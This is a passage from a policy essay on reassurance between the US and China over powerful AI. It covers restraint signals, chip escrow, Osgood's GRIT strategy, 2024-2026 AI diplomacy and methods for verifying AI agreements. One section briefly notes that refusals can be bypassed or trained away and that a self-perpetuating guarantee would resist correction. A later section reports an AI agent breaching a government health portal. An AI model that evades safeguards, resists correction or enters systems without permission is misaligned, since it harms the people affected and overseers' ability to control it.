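Patell and Guest call the main difficulty the power-shift problem. If AI raised the value of trampling from 10 to 100, a penalty of 12 would no longer deter it. Today's penalties also depend on people who may become unwilling or unable to impose them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing if it brought a great victory, and foreign governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. A deposit avoids this second problem because the money is lost whether or not anyone objects. But a sum that is large today might be trivial to an economy that powerful AI had made many times larger.

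#### When the government changes

They call the other difficulty the type-shift problem: a restrained government may become greedy, through an election or because its leaders change their minds once domination is within reach. If p is the chance of this, c the cost of war to the rival and V the cost of being trampled, the rival should wait only if

p ≤ c/V

If a rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can accept up to a 10 percent chance of being trampled. Suppose each presidential election brings a 5 percent chance of a president who would trample the rival. The total chance is about 9.8 percent after two elections and 14 percent after three, so the third election pushes it past what the rival can accept.

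Patell and Guest apply this formula to tied hands, but it better fits signals that only reveal a government's current aims. A penalty large enough to stop a greedy government would also stop a restrained one that later turned greedy. It would fail only if the new leaders wanted the prize much more than anyone had expected, or found a way to remove the penalty. So for a rival worried about future presidents, a signal that binds the country is much more reassuring than evidence that the current president is peaceful.

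#### Ruling an action out

A state can try to make trampling impossible rather than merely costly, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers might build AI that cannot design devastating weapons, or that can but always refuses.

It is difficult to reassure a rival with either an AI that can't design weapons or one that refuses to. Skill at designing weapons may come with general ability, so developers would have to find and remove it. Users often get around refusals, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply train a refusal away. A rival would also need to know that the AI it can see is safe and that no other system is hidden. Even an AI that refuses every military request might produce scientific discoveries that engineers turn into weapons, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse.

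A guarantee that passed from each AI to its successor would solve the last problem, but it would also be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and the guarantee would have to resist such corrections. Someone could also use the same method to make a malicious rule permanent.

### The proposals, from cheap to drastic

The easiest proposal to carry out is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. Patell and Guest point out that the United States has already promised this respect in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. Publishing the rule would take little effort and might do some good, but its effect would be small because training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and a government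 that made Anthropic withdraw its best models by sending one letter could probably get a specification changed too.

The wording would also cause disputes. Beijing says Taiwan is part of China, so it could argue that an American model respecting Chinese sovereignty must refuse to help defend the island. Washington would reject that reading. A narrower rule against overthrowing another government or attacking its nuclear forces would avoid most of this dispute.

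Limits built into chips would be harder to remove than limits written in a document. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms on AI chips that could stop a system from having certain abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. These mechanisms would not solve the problem of harmless research that leads to weapons, because a chip can't easily detect whether a new material will be used in a battery or a missile.

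They also suggest several institutional checks. Presidents could appoint people with a record of caution about using force, though a rival may wonder how those people would behave with far more power. Congress could demand fuller reports on Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's most secret projects, where AI-designed weapons would probably end up. The defense secretary can currently limit reports on some of these programs to a handful of members. Banning such limits for AI weapons might reassure rivals, but it might also convince them that the weapons were about to arrive.

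Other checks would give Congress more say over war. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress, as Trump did against Iran's nuclear program in 2025. Bills to change the rules on war powers failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023. The 2014 bill covered combat expected to last more than a week, so it might not have applied to a first strike using AI, which could be over in an hour. The rules for covert action also have gaps. A president must normally inform the intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders and renew that secrecy after 180 days.

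None of these laws would stop a determined president with a decisive advantage. Their best use may be to warn other governments. If Congress required its own consent for a first strike and later repealed the requirement, foreign governments would know that something had changed.

#### A deposit of chips

Escrow comes closest to what the theory requires. An independent third party holds valuable assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its word. If the assets were all returned on a single date, Washington could wait until then and attack afterward. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit with no required end date. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

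Keeping chips abroad resembles giving up the weapon in the example above, because a restrained government would lose little by it while a greedy one would risk losing all its chips. The United States could try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

The deposit must be worth more to the United States than dominating its rival, and nobody knows how much that is. It would also conflict with American policy, which tightened controls on chips in foreign data centers in November 2026. It is hard to think of a host country independent enough for Beijing to trust and secure enough for Washington to send it thousands of its best chips.

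Patell and Guest describe two more mechanisms, both far from current technology. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. They would need to make up a large share of the arsenal and be impossible to trick about whether an attack had occurred. A simpler version would disable a missile that entered forbidden airspace. "Automatic degradation" would punish a first strike by, for example, cutting the power to the attacker's military data centers.

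The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic punishment, since UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China declared the move invalid, so even an automatic penalty can depend on whether governments agree that it was validly triggered.

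### A doubtful rival is easier to reassure

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But China can doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, and that the United States would abuse it. The measures only have to keep China's estimate of the overall chance of such abuse low enough that war does not seem worthwhile.

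In the earlier example of preventive attack, a government had reason to race if it saw more than a 4 percent chance of domination, and to strike first if it saw more than a 20 percent chance. The table multiplies China's three doubts together.

| Advantage is possible | US gets it | US would abuse it | Chance of domination | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Race |
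| 50% | 50% | 15% | 3.75% | Neither |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% | Strike |
| 90% | 80% | 25% | 18% | Race |
| 90% | 80% | 5% | 3.6% | Neither |

The numbers are invented, but they support Patell and Guest's view that partial reassurance can be useful. In the last three rows, halving China's fear of abuse is enough to prevent a strike, but to end the race, China would have to become almost sure of American good intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* is mainly about preventing war, and its measures look more promising for that than for slowing the race.

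The table also suggests that reassurance works better if it starts early. As AI improves, China may become more confident that a decisive advantage is possible and that someone will soon have it. The United States would then have to do more to keep the overall chance low. Small sacrifices made now might be worth more than large ones made in a crisis.

China may also expect to catch up. If it thought an American advantage would last five years, it would need to trust the promise for only that long. With a 5 percent risk at each election, the total risk would stay within the 10 percent limit above if the promise had to survive one or two presidents, but not if it had to last for decades.

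### Signals that reach the wrong audience

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) applies the same four types of cost to AI more broadly. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), tools that track chips in data centers (installment costs) and work on models whose reasoning people can inspect (reducible costs). CSET treats all four as useful, while Patell and Guest find that sunk and installment costs can't prove restraint.

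The two can be reconciled, because CSET covers many kinds of message. Spending money on test facilities is good evidence that a government takes testing seriously, but poor evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage, since a greedy government also wants reliable weapons. Tracking chips might do more to reassure a rival, though because of what the rival could learn from the records, not what the tools cost.

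CSET warns that signals can backfire when several audiences are watching. American officials have promoted "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy. This reassures some allies, but CSET notes that it could cause a rift with partners who don't share those values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. Chinese officials, who already worry that Western AI will undermine Party rule, may hear the phrase as a threat.

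Companies complicate matters further because they judge costs differently from governments. One of CSET's cases is the private development of language models, including Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until rivals had released comparable ones. By giving up an early lead in the market, Anthropic sent other developers a costly signal that it would not rush, but a foreign ministry might not have noticed it.

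Anthropic's handling of Mythos is a clearer case of a costly signal that alarmed a rival. The company gave up sales by keeping the model from the public, but this didn't reassure officials in Beijing, because a greedy United States would also have kept the model from China.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that governments must decide whether to reveal an AI capability, how, and through which channel. It recommends rehearsing signals in exercises with both allies and competitors. That seems sensible, since a Chinese participant could have told Anthropic in advance how the Mythos announcement would look from Beijing.

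### Why restrain the stronger side?

Some Americans will see this restraint as an undue concession. The United States leads in AI and does not want to destroy anyone, so they see no reason for it to make sacrifices to calm governments that threaten their neighbors. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a preventive war would do it enormous harm even if it won. They point out that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. Their source is Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist who thinks relying on mutual vulnerability today would be a mistake.

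The reply is convincing for commitments that leave American defenses intact. A ban on unprovoked first strikes would take away little that the United States needs to protect Taiwan or itself. The reply is less convincing for active shields, which an enemy might trick into staying locked during an attack, or for a deposit that a host country could seize on a false pretext.

A more serious worry is that Beijing might learn to win concessions by looking frightened. If expressing alarm about American AI won one promise, Chinese officials could express more alarm and ask for another, perhaps about Taiwan. This is the risk of making concessions under the deterrence model. Patell and Guest leave it as a question for further research, but provisionally suggest sticking to commitments that protect sovereignty. Washington could also announce in advance which promises it would refuse.

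Even in the deterrence model, threats must come with some reassurance. Yoder cites Thomas Schelling's point that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" works only if it includes a promise not to shoot someone who stops. If Beijing believed that Washington would use a decisive advantage to overthrow the Communist Party whatever China did about Taiwan, the American threat to defend the island would be a much weaker deterrent, because China would gain little by leaving Taiwan alone.

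## Step-by-step reciprocal concessions

A single concession seldom shows whether a government is frightened or greedy, so the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a long series of small ones. He had noticed that an arms race can escalate without a treaty, as each state answers the other's step with a larger one of its own choosing. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he suggested reversing this process through a plan he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

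### Osgood's rules

A government that follows the plan publicly announces what each step will be and when it will happen, and explains that the step is part of a policy of reducing tension. Otherwise, a rival that sees a tank division withdraw may think the government has run short of money.

The government then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If it waited for a promise, it would be back in an ordinary negotiation, with each side wanting the other to go first.

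The state making a concession invites its rival to reciprocate but doesn't demand it, because a demand would make any reply look like submission. The rival may respond in a different field and at its own pace.

Throughout, the government keeps its ability to retaliate. Osgood ruled out any step that would weaken the American nuclear deterrent or leave the country unable to respond to a conventional attack. If the rival takes advantage of a step, the government resists firmly enough to restore the earlier position, then continues the plan.

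If the rival reciprocates, the government's next step can be larger and riskier. If not, the government keeps taking low-risk steps for some time, because a suspicious rival will probably treat the first few as tricks. Osgood also wanted steps that the rival could verify for itself.

GRIT resembles tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). But once two tit-for-tat players are both hostile, they stay hostile, because each keeps copying the other. Under GRIT, one side keeps making friendly moves until the other responds.

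The stag hunt payoffs in the first section show how much a state loses by persisting in this way. Mutual building was worth 2 to each state, mutual restraint 4, and holding back alone 0. Suppose both states are building, and one holds back on 5 percent of its program in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third, while its rival does not respond. If the payoffs apply to each part of the program separately, the first state loses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.6 in all. If the rival then matches the 15 percent, each state gains 0.3 a year compared with mutual building, and the first state recovers its loss in two years.

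If the state believes in a decisive first-mover advantage and values holding back alone at −20, it loses 6.6 over the same three years and needs 22 years to recover. So a government that fears a decisive advantage will see even small unanswered steps as a large loss, unless it can choose steps that don't affect who wins the race.

### In the laboratory

Psychologists tested parts of the plan in games with small stakes. In *Inducing Trust* (1968), Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick had students play a miniature arms race in which each player repeatedly chose how many missiles to turn into factories. Some students unknowingly faced a program that copied their previous move, and others faced one that disarmed slightly more than they had. Students cooperated more with either program than pairs of real players did with each other. The program that disarmed slightly more drew only a little more cooperation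 than the one that copied.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues added the announcements. In a typical experiment, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent that began by competing, then announced that it would cooperate and did so. Lindskold and Michael Collins reported in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978) that both groups and individuals cooperated more in response to this strategy than to tit for tat.

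Kindness without retaliation did badly in *The Effectiveness of Pacifist Strategies in Bargaining Games* (Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford, 1965). Each player had to share a message channel with a simulated partner, and either could give the other an electric shock. The partner refused to use the shocks and appealed for fair turns. Most players who had set out to dominate the partner kept doing so.

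In experiments reported in *Bargaining and Group Decision Making* (1960), Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker had students bargain as buyer and seller, and found that generous early offers could raise what the other side hoped to get. A rival that receives a concession might therefore ask for more, as the deterrence model predicts.

The experiments support Osgood's combination of announced cooperation and the ability to retaliate more than they support generosity in general. They are weaker evidence about governments, because the players saw every move immediately and knew its value, whereas Washington and Beijing can disagree about whether an act was a concession.

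### Kennedy's summer

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. On June 15 Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that he had halted production of strategic bombers. Five days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In October Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

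In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), a study of these months, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that the Soviet Union had answered each American initiative, usually in proportion, and that the thaw slowed in the autumn as Washington became reluctant to go further. Kennedy's assassination in November ended the experiment before it was clear how far it would have gone.

Etzioni also recognized that neither side had given up much. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests in 1962, needed a year or more to study the results, and could go on testing underground. Moscow was reportedly phasing out its bombers anyway. A greedy state could have made either concession, so neither was strong evidence about motives.

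Other causes also contributed. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders, Khrushchev was quarreling with China, and negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. Probably both governments already wanted an agreement, and Kennedy's announcement gave Khrushchev a way to reply without seeming to give in. This helped, but it was a smaller effect than changing a hostile government's mind.

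### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev went much further, with far less encouragement. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and the Soviet Union resumed testing only in February 1987. That December he signed a treaty under which his country destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In 1988 he began withdrawing from Afghanistan and promised the cuts in Eastern Europe that Montgomery finds so convincing.

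Alan Collins argued in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the End of the Cold War* (1998) that the method explains much of how the Cold War ended. Gorbachev announced his steps, carried them out, and persisted until Western leaders stopped believing he was bluffing. Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, said in Moscow in 1988 that he had been talking about another time.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, stress Soviet economic decline instead. Moscow could no longer afford the competition, and its isolation kept it out of the international production that was making its rivals richer. On this account, the concessions were a retreat, and Washington did well to hold firm and accept them.

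The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because decline can explain why Gorbachev made concessions and the way he made them can explain why Washington eventually believed him. But GRIT is meant to elicit reciprocal concessions, and the United States gave back much less than it received. Within three years of the 1988 speech, the Soviet Union had lost its allies and then dissolved. A government in Beijing is unlikely to see this history as a reason to make the first concession.

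The exchange of autumn 1991 better supports the method. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and remove nuclear weapons from surface ships. He invited Moscow to match him, and Gorbachev did so on October 5. This time the stronger side moved first, without a treaty. It also had an urgent fear for the safety of nuclear weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. There were no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its share.

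### From Woodside to Lima

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about an emergency hotline for AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought a large delegation and wanted to discuss the risk that people might lose control of AI. Four people who attended told a newspaper that the Chinese officials dismissed this risk as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "being a trap". His 2022 speech about seeking the largest possible lead had given Chinese officials some reason to think so.

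The next step came closer to Osgood's plan than anything else in the talks. The Pentagon had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match them. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

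The United States announced a step, invited a reply, and got one two years later. But keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons required neither side to give up anything it wanted, and the published sentence didn't cover the software that warns a president of an attack. Sullivan still valued it as a "breaking of the seal" and told Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He says they didn't seem interested.

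### The revival after Mythos

By May 2026, the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed American officials, who were quietly discussing an emergency channel again before Trump's state visit to Beijing. Relations were otherwise poor. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and refineries, and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

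The Beijing visit, from May 13 to 15, produced new channels for dialogue but little definite on AI. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had made the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. American and Chinese officials next discussed AI on September 20, alongside trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

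The official US and Chinese texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are nearly identical, except that Washington announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing an AI dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and the White House said both leaders had accepted his term, but Beijing's text didn't use it. The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

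In a speech in New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel in the preparatory talks, gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He added that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted foreign data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies.

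### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

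No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing's version is vaguer. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account doesn't mention limits on military systems, and Washington hasn't explained how much human involvement would be enough, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. A commander might have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, which would be very different rules for a swarm of a thousand drones.

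Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Trump told reporters that there would be "joint guardrails" and that both countries wanted moderate regulation (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). At the summit, however, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Seven weeks before Shenzhen, his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

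The leaders' next chance to add detail is the G20 summit near Miami on December 14 and 15. ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026) reported on December 4 that they were expected to meet there one-on-one for the fourth time since May.

### How the talks measure up

| Osgood's rule | American and Chinese conduct on AI |
|---|---|
| Announce each step | Both governments announced the September agreements, but only Washington announced the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions |
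| Carry it out on schedule | The September agreement set no date for the incident channel to open |
| Invite a reply, don't demand it | The Nuclear Posture Review and Dean's invitation fit; almost everything since has been a joint statement |
| Keep the ability to retaliate | Both have kept all of it |
| Enlarge steps that are answered | The subject widened from nuclear weapons in 2024 to major military actions in 2026, with less on paper |

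Both governments have shown the caution Osgood required but have rarely made the first moves he wanted. Neither side has to go first in a joint statement, so such statements are easy to sign and are poor evidence of either side's intentions.

Governments have taken one-sided steps outside the talks, but undermined some of these steps themselves. When Washington lifted its ban on the H20 chip in 2025, Lutnick's remark about addicting Chinese developers broke Osgood's rule that a government should explain a concession as an effort to reduce tension. Beijing's two-month extension of its pause on the minerals ban, in November 2026, was closer to Osgood's method because it came just after new chip restrictions. But Beijing didn't present the extension as an opening move or ask for anything comparable in return.

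### Steps that would fit

A good first step would require little sacrifice, be easy for the other side to observe, and leave both deterrents intact. Reporting accidents comes close to meeting these criteria. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that a likely trigger for the incident channel would be an AI agent entering the other country's websites or networks without permission. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, so the problem has already crossed borders.

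Washington could start before Beijing agrees on the details. It could announce that from a fixed date it will notify China within two days of learning that an American company's agent has entered a Chinese network, and invite China to do the same. Triolo points out that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and probably a technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

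Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, also prefers small practical steps to grand agreements. She suggests technical exchanges on safety testing, work on shared terminology, and joint or parallel exercises that simulate one side's system failing and the other side misreading the failure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Either government could publish such scenarios on its own.

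The steps could then grow along these lines:

| | The United States could | China could |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Report accidental intrusions by American AI agents | Do the same for Chinese agents |
| If China answers | Publish which military decisions a person must make | Publish its own list |
| If both go on | Have American companies find flaws in software that Chinese hospitals use, and hand over the repairs | Publish safety tests of its best models before release |
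| Later | Suspend one export restriction for a fixed period | End the minerals ban instead of pausing it |

The third American step is the most informative, because a state planning to attack those hospitals would lose something by repairing their software. It also doesn't require handing over the model that found the flaws. The last step is the riskiest, though Washington could reverse it. Beijing could just as well go first, and its first step would surprise Americans more.

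### Too cheap or too dangerous

Skeptics can dismiss the small steps as promises that require no sacrifice. Generals who already want to keep the final decision give up nothing when their government promises that a human will approve major military operations. Even a working communication channel may go unused in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

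Larger steps invite the opposite complaint. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins easier terms in negotiations, citing examples such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity talks. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

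Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in advanced AI as it claims. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that Washington should base its AI diplomacy on its own interests. In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the think tank CSIS, saw almost no support for formal talks among American policymakers, because they believed the winner would take everything.

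A step that gives nothing away can't be exploited, so the two complaints don't apply to the same step. Osgood needed steps that gave something away without leaving too much to exploit, and in Kydd's model the range of such steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. A patient greedy state could also reciprocate every small step, wait for a large one and then cheat. GRIT limits a government's early losses to such a rival, but doesn't help it identify the rival before the stakes are high.

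People still disagree about how much the small steps can achieve before then. McGuire, the former American official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he sees some value in talking about risks. Sam Bresnick of CSET expects only a conversation at first about how each country sees the dangers. An accident-reporting rule would be useful even if neither government ever trusted the other, because if an American agent got into a bank's network, Chinese officials would at least hear about it from Washington first.

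## Verification, and what inspection costs the inspected

Osgood wanted steps that a rival could check for itself. Outsiders can see whether a government has lifted an export restriction, but not whether it has kept a promise not to train a stronger model, because satellites show the data center and not what its chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's reply to an interviewer who asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

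Verification, which lets parties check that an agreement is being kept, would answer Vance's worry. But inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying usually learn other things as well.

### Why arms control is so rare

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely agree to spend less when many would be better off doing so. They argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a government can always let its rival's inspectors look wherever they like. With enough inspection, neither side would have to trust the other, or even know whether the other was greedy.

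Inspection that can deter cheating may also show a rival how to attack or outdo the inspected state. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Suppose, as in the first section, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and mutual building is worth 2. Suppose also that secret cheating is worth 10 if nobody notices and 2 if inspectors notice, because the race then resumes. If inspectors notice with probability q, cheating is worth 10 − 8q on average, so a state will keep the agreement only if q is at least 75 percent. But if each 30 percentage points of q expose secrets worth 1 to the inspected state, it will accept a q of at most 60 percent, because the agreement is worth only 2 more than a race. The two governments therefore can't agree. If a better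 method halved the exposure, inspection at 75 percent would expose secrets worth 1.25, and they could agree.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected him, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

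Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Inspectors would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and shown France how little a British promise to defend it was worth.

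The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled on narrower rights, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed nothing about the others. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the inspections good enough.

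Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose the cases themselves, and other causes also mattered in each, such as Germany's wish to rearm. Still, their argument explains well why treaties covered some weapons and left out others.

### What an inspector of AI might learn

AI is likely to be hard to inspect by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian ones, or housed with other secrets. They say cyber weapons are much harder to limit than warships.

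Inspection exposes algorithms more than any other secret. An inspector who watches a training run closely enough to know its purpose may also learn how the developer gets more from each chip, and can carry the idea home in his head. The United States probably has more to lose from this, since its companies lead.

Checking whether model weights are secure is itself a security risk. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors may easily confirm that a site is secure enough to prevent chip theft, but they may find it harder to confirm the much higher security that weights need. They would have to look for gaps in the defenses, and their own government could exploit any they found.

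A list of data centers could help a government that might sabotage them, but big sites are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. A full count of its chips would be more awkward for China. Beijing would have to either admit to having smuggled chips or leave them out and risk looking like a cheat, and a low total would reveal a shortage.

### Methods that try to reveal less

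In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm that the work a state declares is what the state says it is and follows the rules, that known data centers aren't doing anything else, and that there are no hidden data centers. They propose six largely independent ways of checking, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all.

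A state could declare its data centers and the chips in them, and inspectors could begin by comparing the chips' identifying numbers with that list. They could also compare the electricity a site uses with what the declared chips should need, since a large excess would suggest undeclared chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested power readings on real chips and found that the readings limit hidden computation only weakly on their own, but much better when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

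Under these proposals, an inspector can have part of a training run repeated without seeing it. While a model trains, its developer regularly records hashes, which are short codes computed from the weights. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but any later change to them would produce a different hash. The inspector then picks a small piece of the training at random. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which a protected area of a chip loads the saved model, checks it against the recorded hashes, repeats that piece of training and compares the results. The inspector learns only whether the piece passed or failed.

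That method covers fine-tuning and everyday use of private models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates similar checks on training as still needing research. It also describes a tamper-proof box for AI chips that would record how much computing they did and which data they used, and erase its secrets if anyone broke in.

Both governments would have to trust the protected chip, and each might distrust one made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid this problem by proposing a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer kept the data. An optical splitter would give the developer a copy of everything the inspector received, so the developer could confirm that the device had sent only hashes.

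The inspector could later pick hashes at random and ask for the matching data, which a separate secure facility would check. If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

An inspector who checks 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of catching a developer who misreports one record in a thousand, but only a 3 percent chance if the developer misreports one in 100,000.

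The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data center through the cables. It would not prevent the work itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

| Method | What the inspected state gives up | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Whatever its staff reveal | Governments can use these now |
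| Counting declared chips | Locations and total compute | Needs no new invention, but no agreement requires it |
| Security features inside chips | Records of what the chips did | Some are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Power readings | A rough level of activity | Researchers have tested them on real chips |
| Re-running pieces of training | Nothing, if the protected chip works | Algorithms exist, but large runs need more research |
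| Hashing all traffic | Hashes only | A design |
| Approval of each run by several governments | The power to start a run alone | No prototype |

The methods that protect secrets best are mostly the least developed. Those that rely on people are ready to use, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are in on the cheating and how loyal they are.

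Baker and colleagues also note that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. A treaty probably needs a rule like this, but American officials reasoned this way about Saddam Hussein and were wrong. The rule would be fairer if inspectors asked for nothing that an honest state had good reason to hide.

### A response window that shrinks

Even good inspection helps only if it leaves a state time to react after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why this response window might close even if both sides keep their word.

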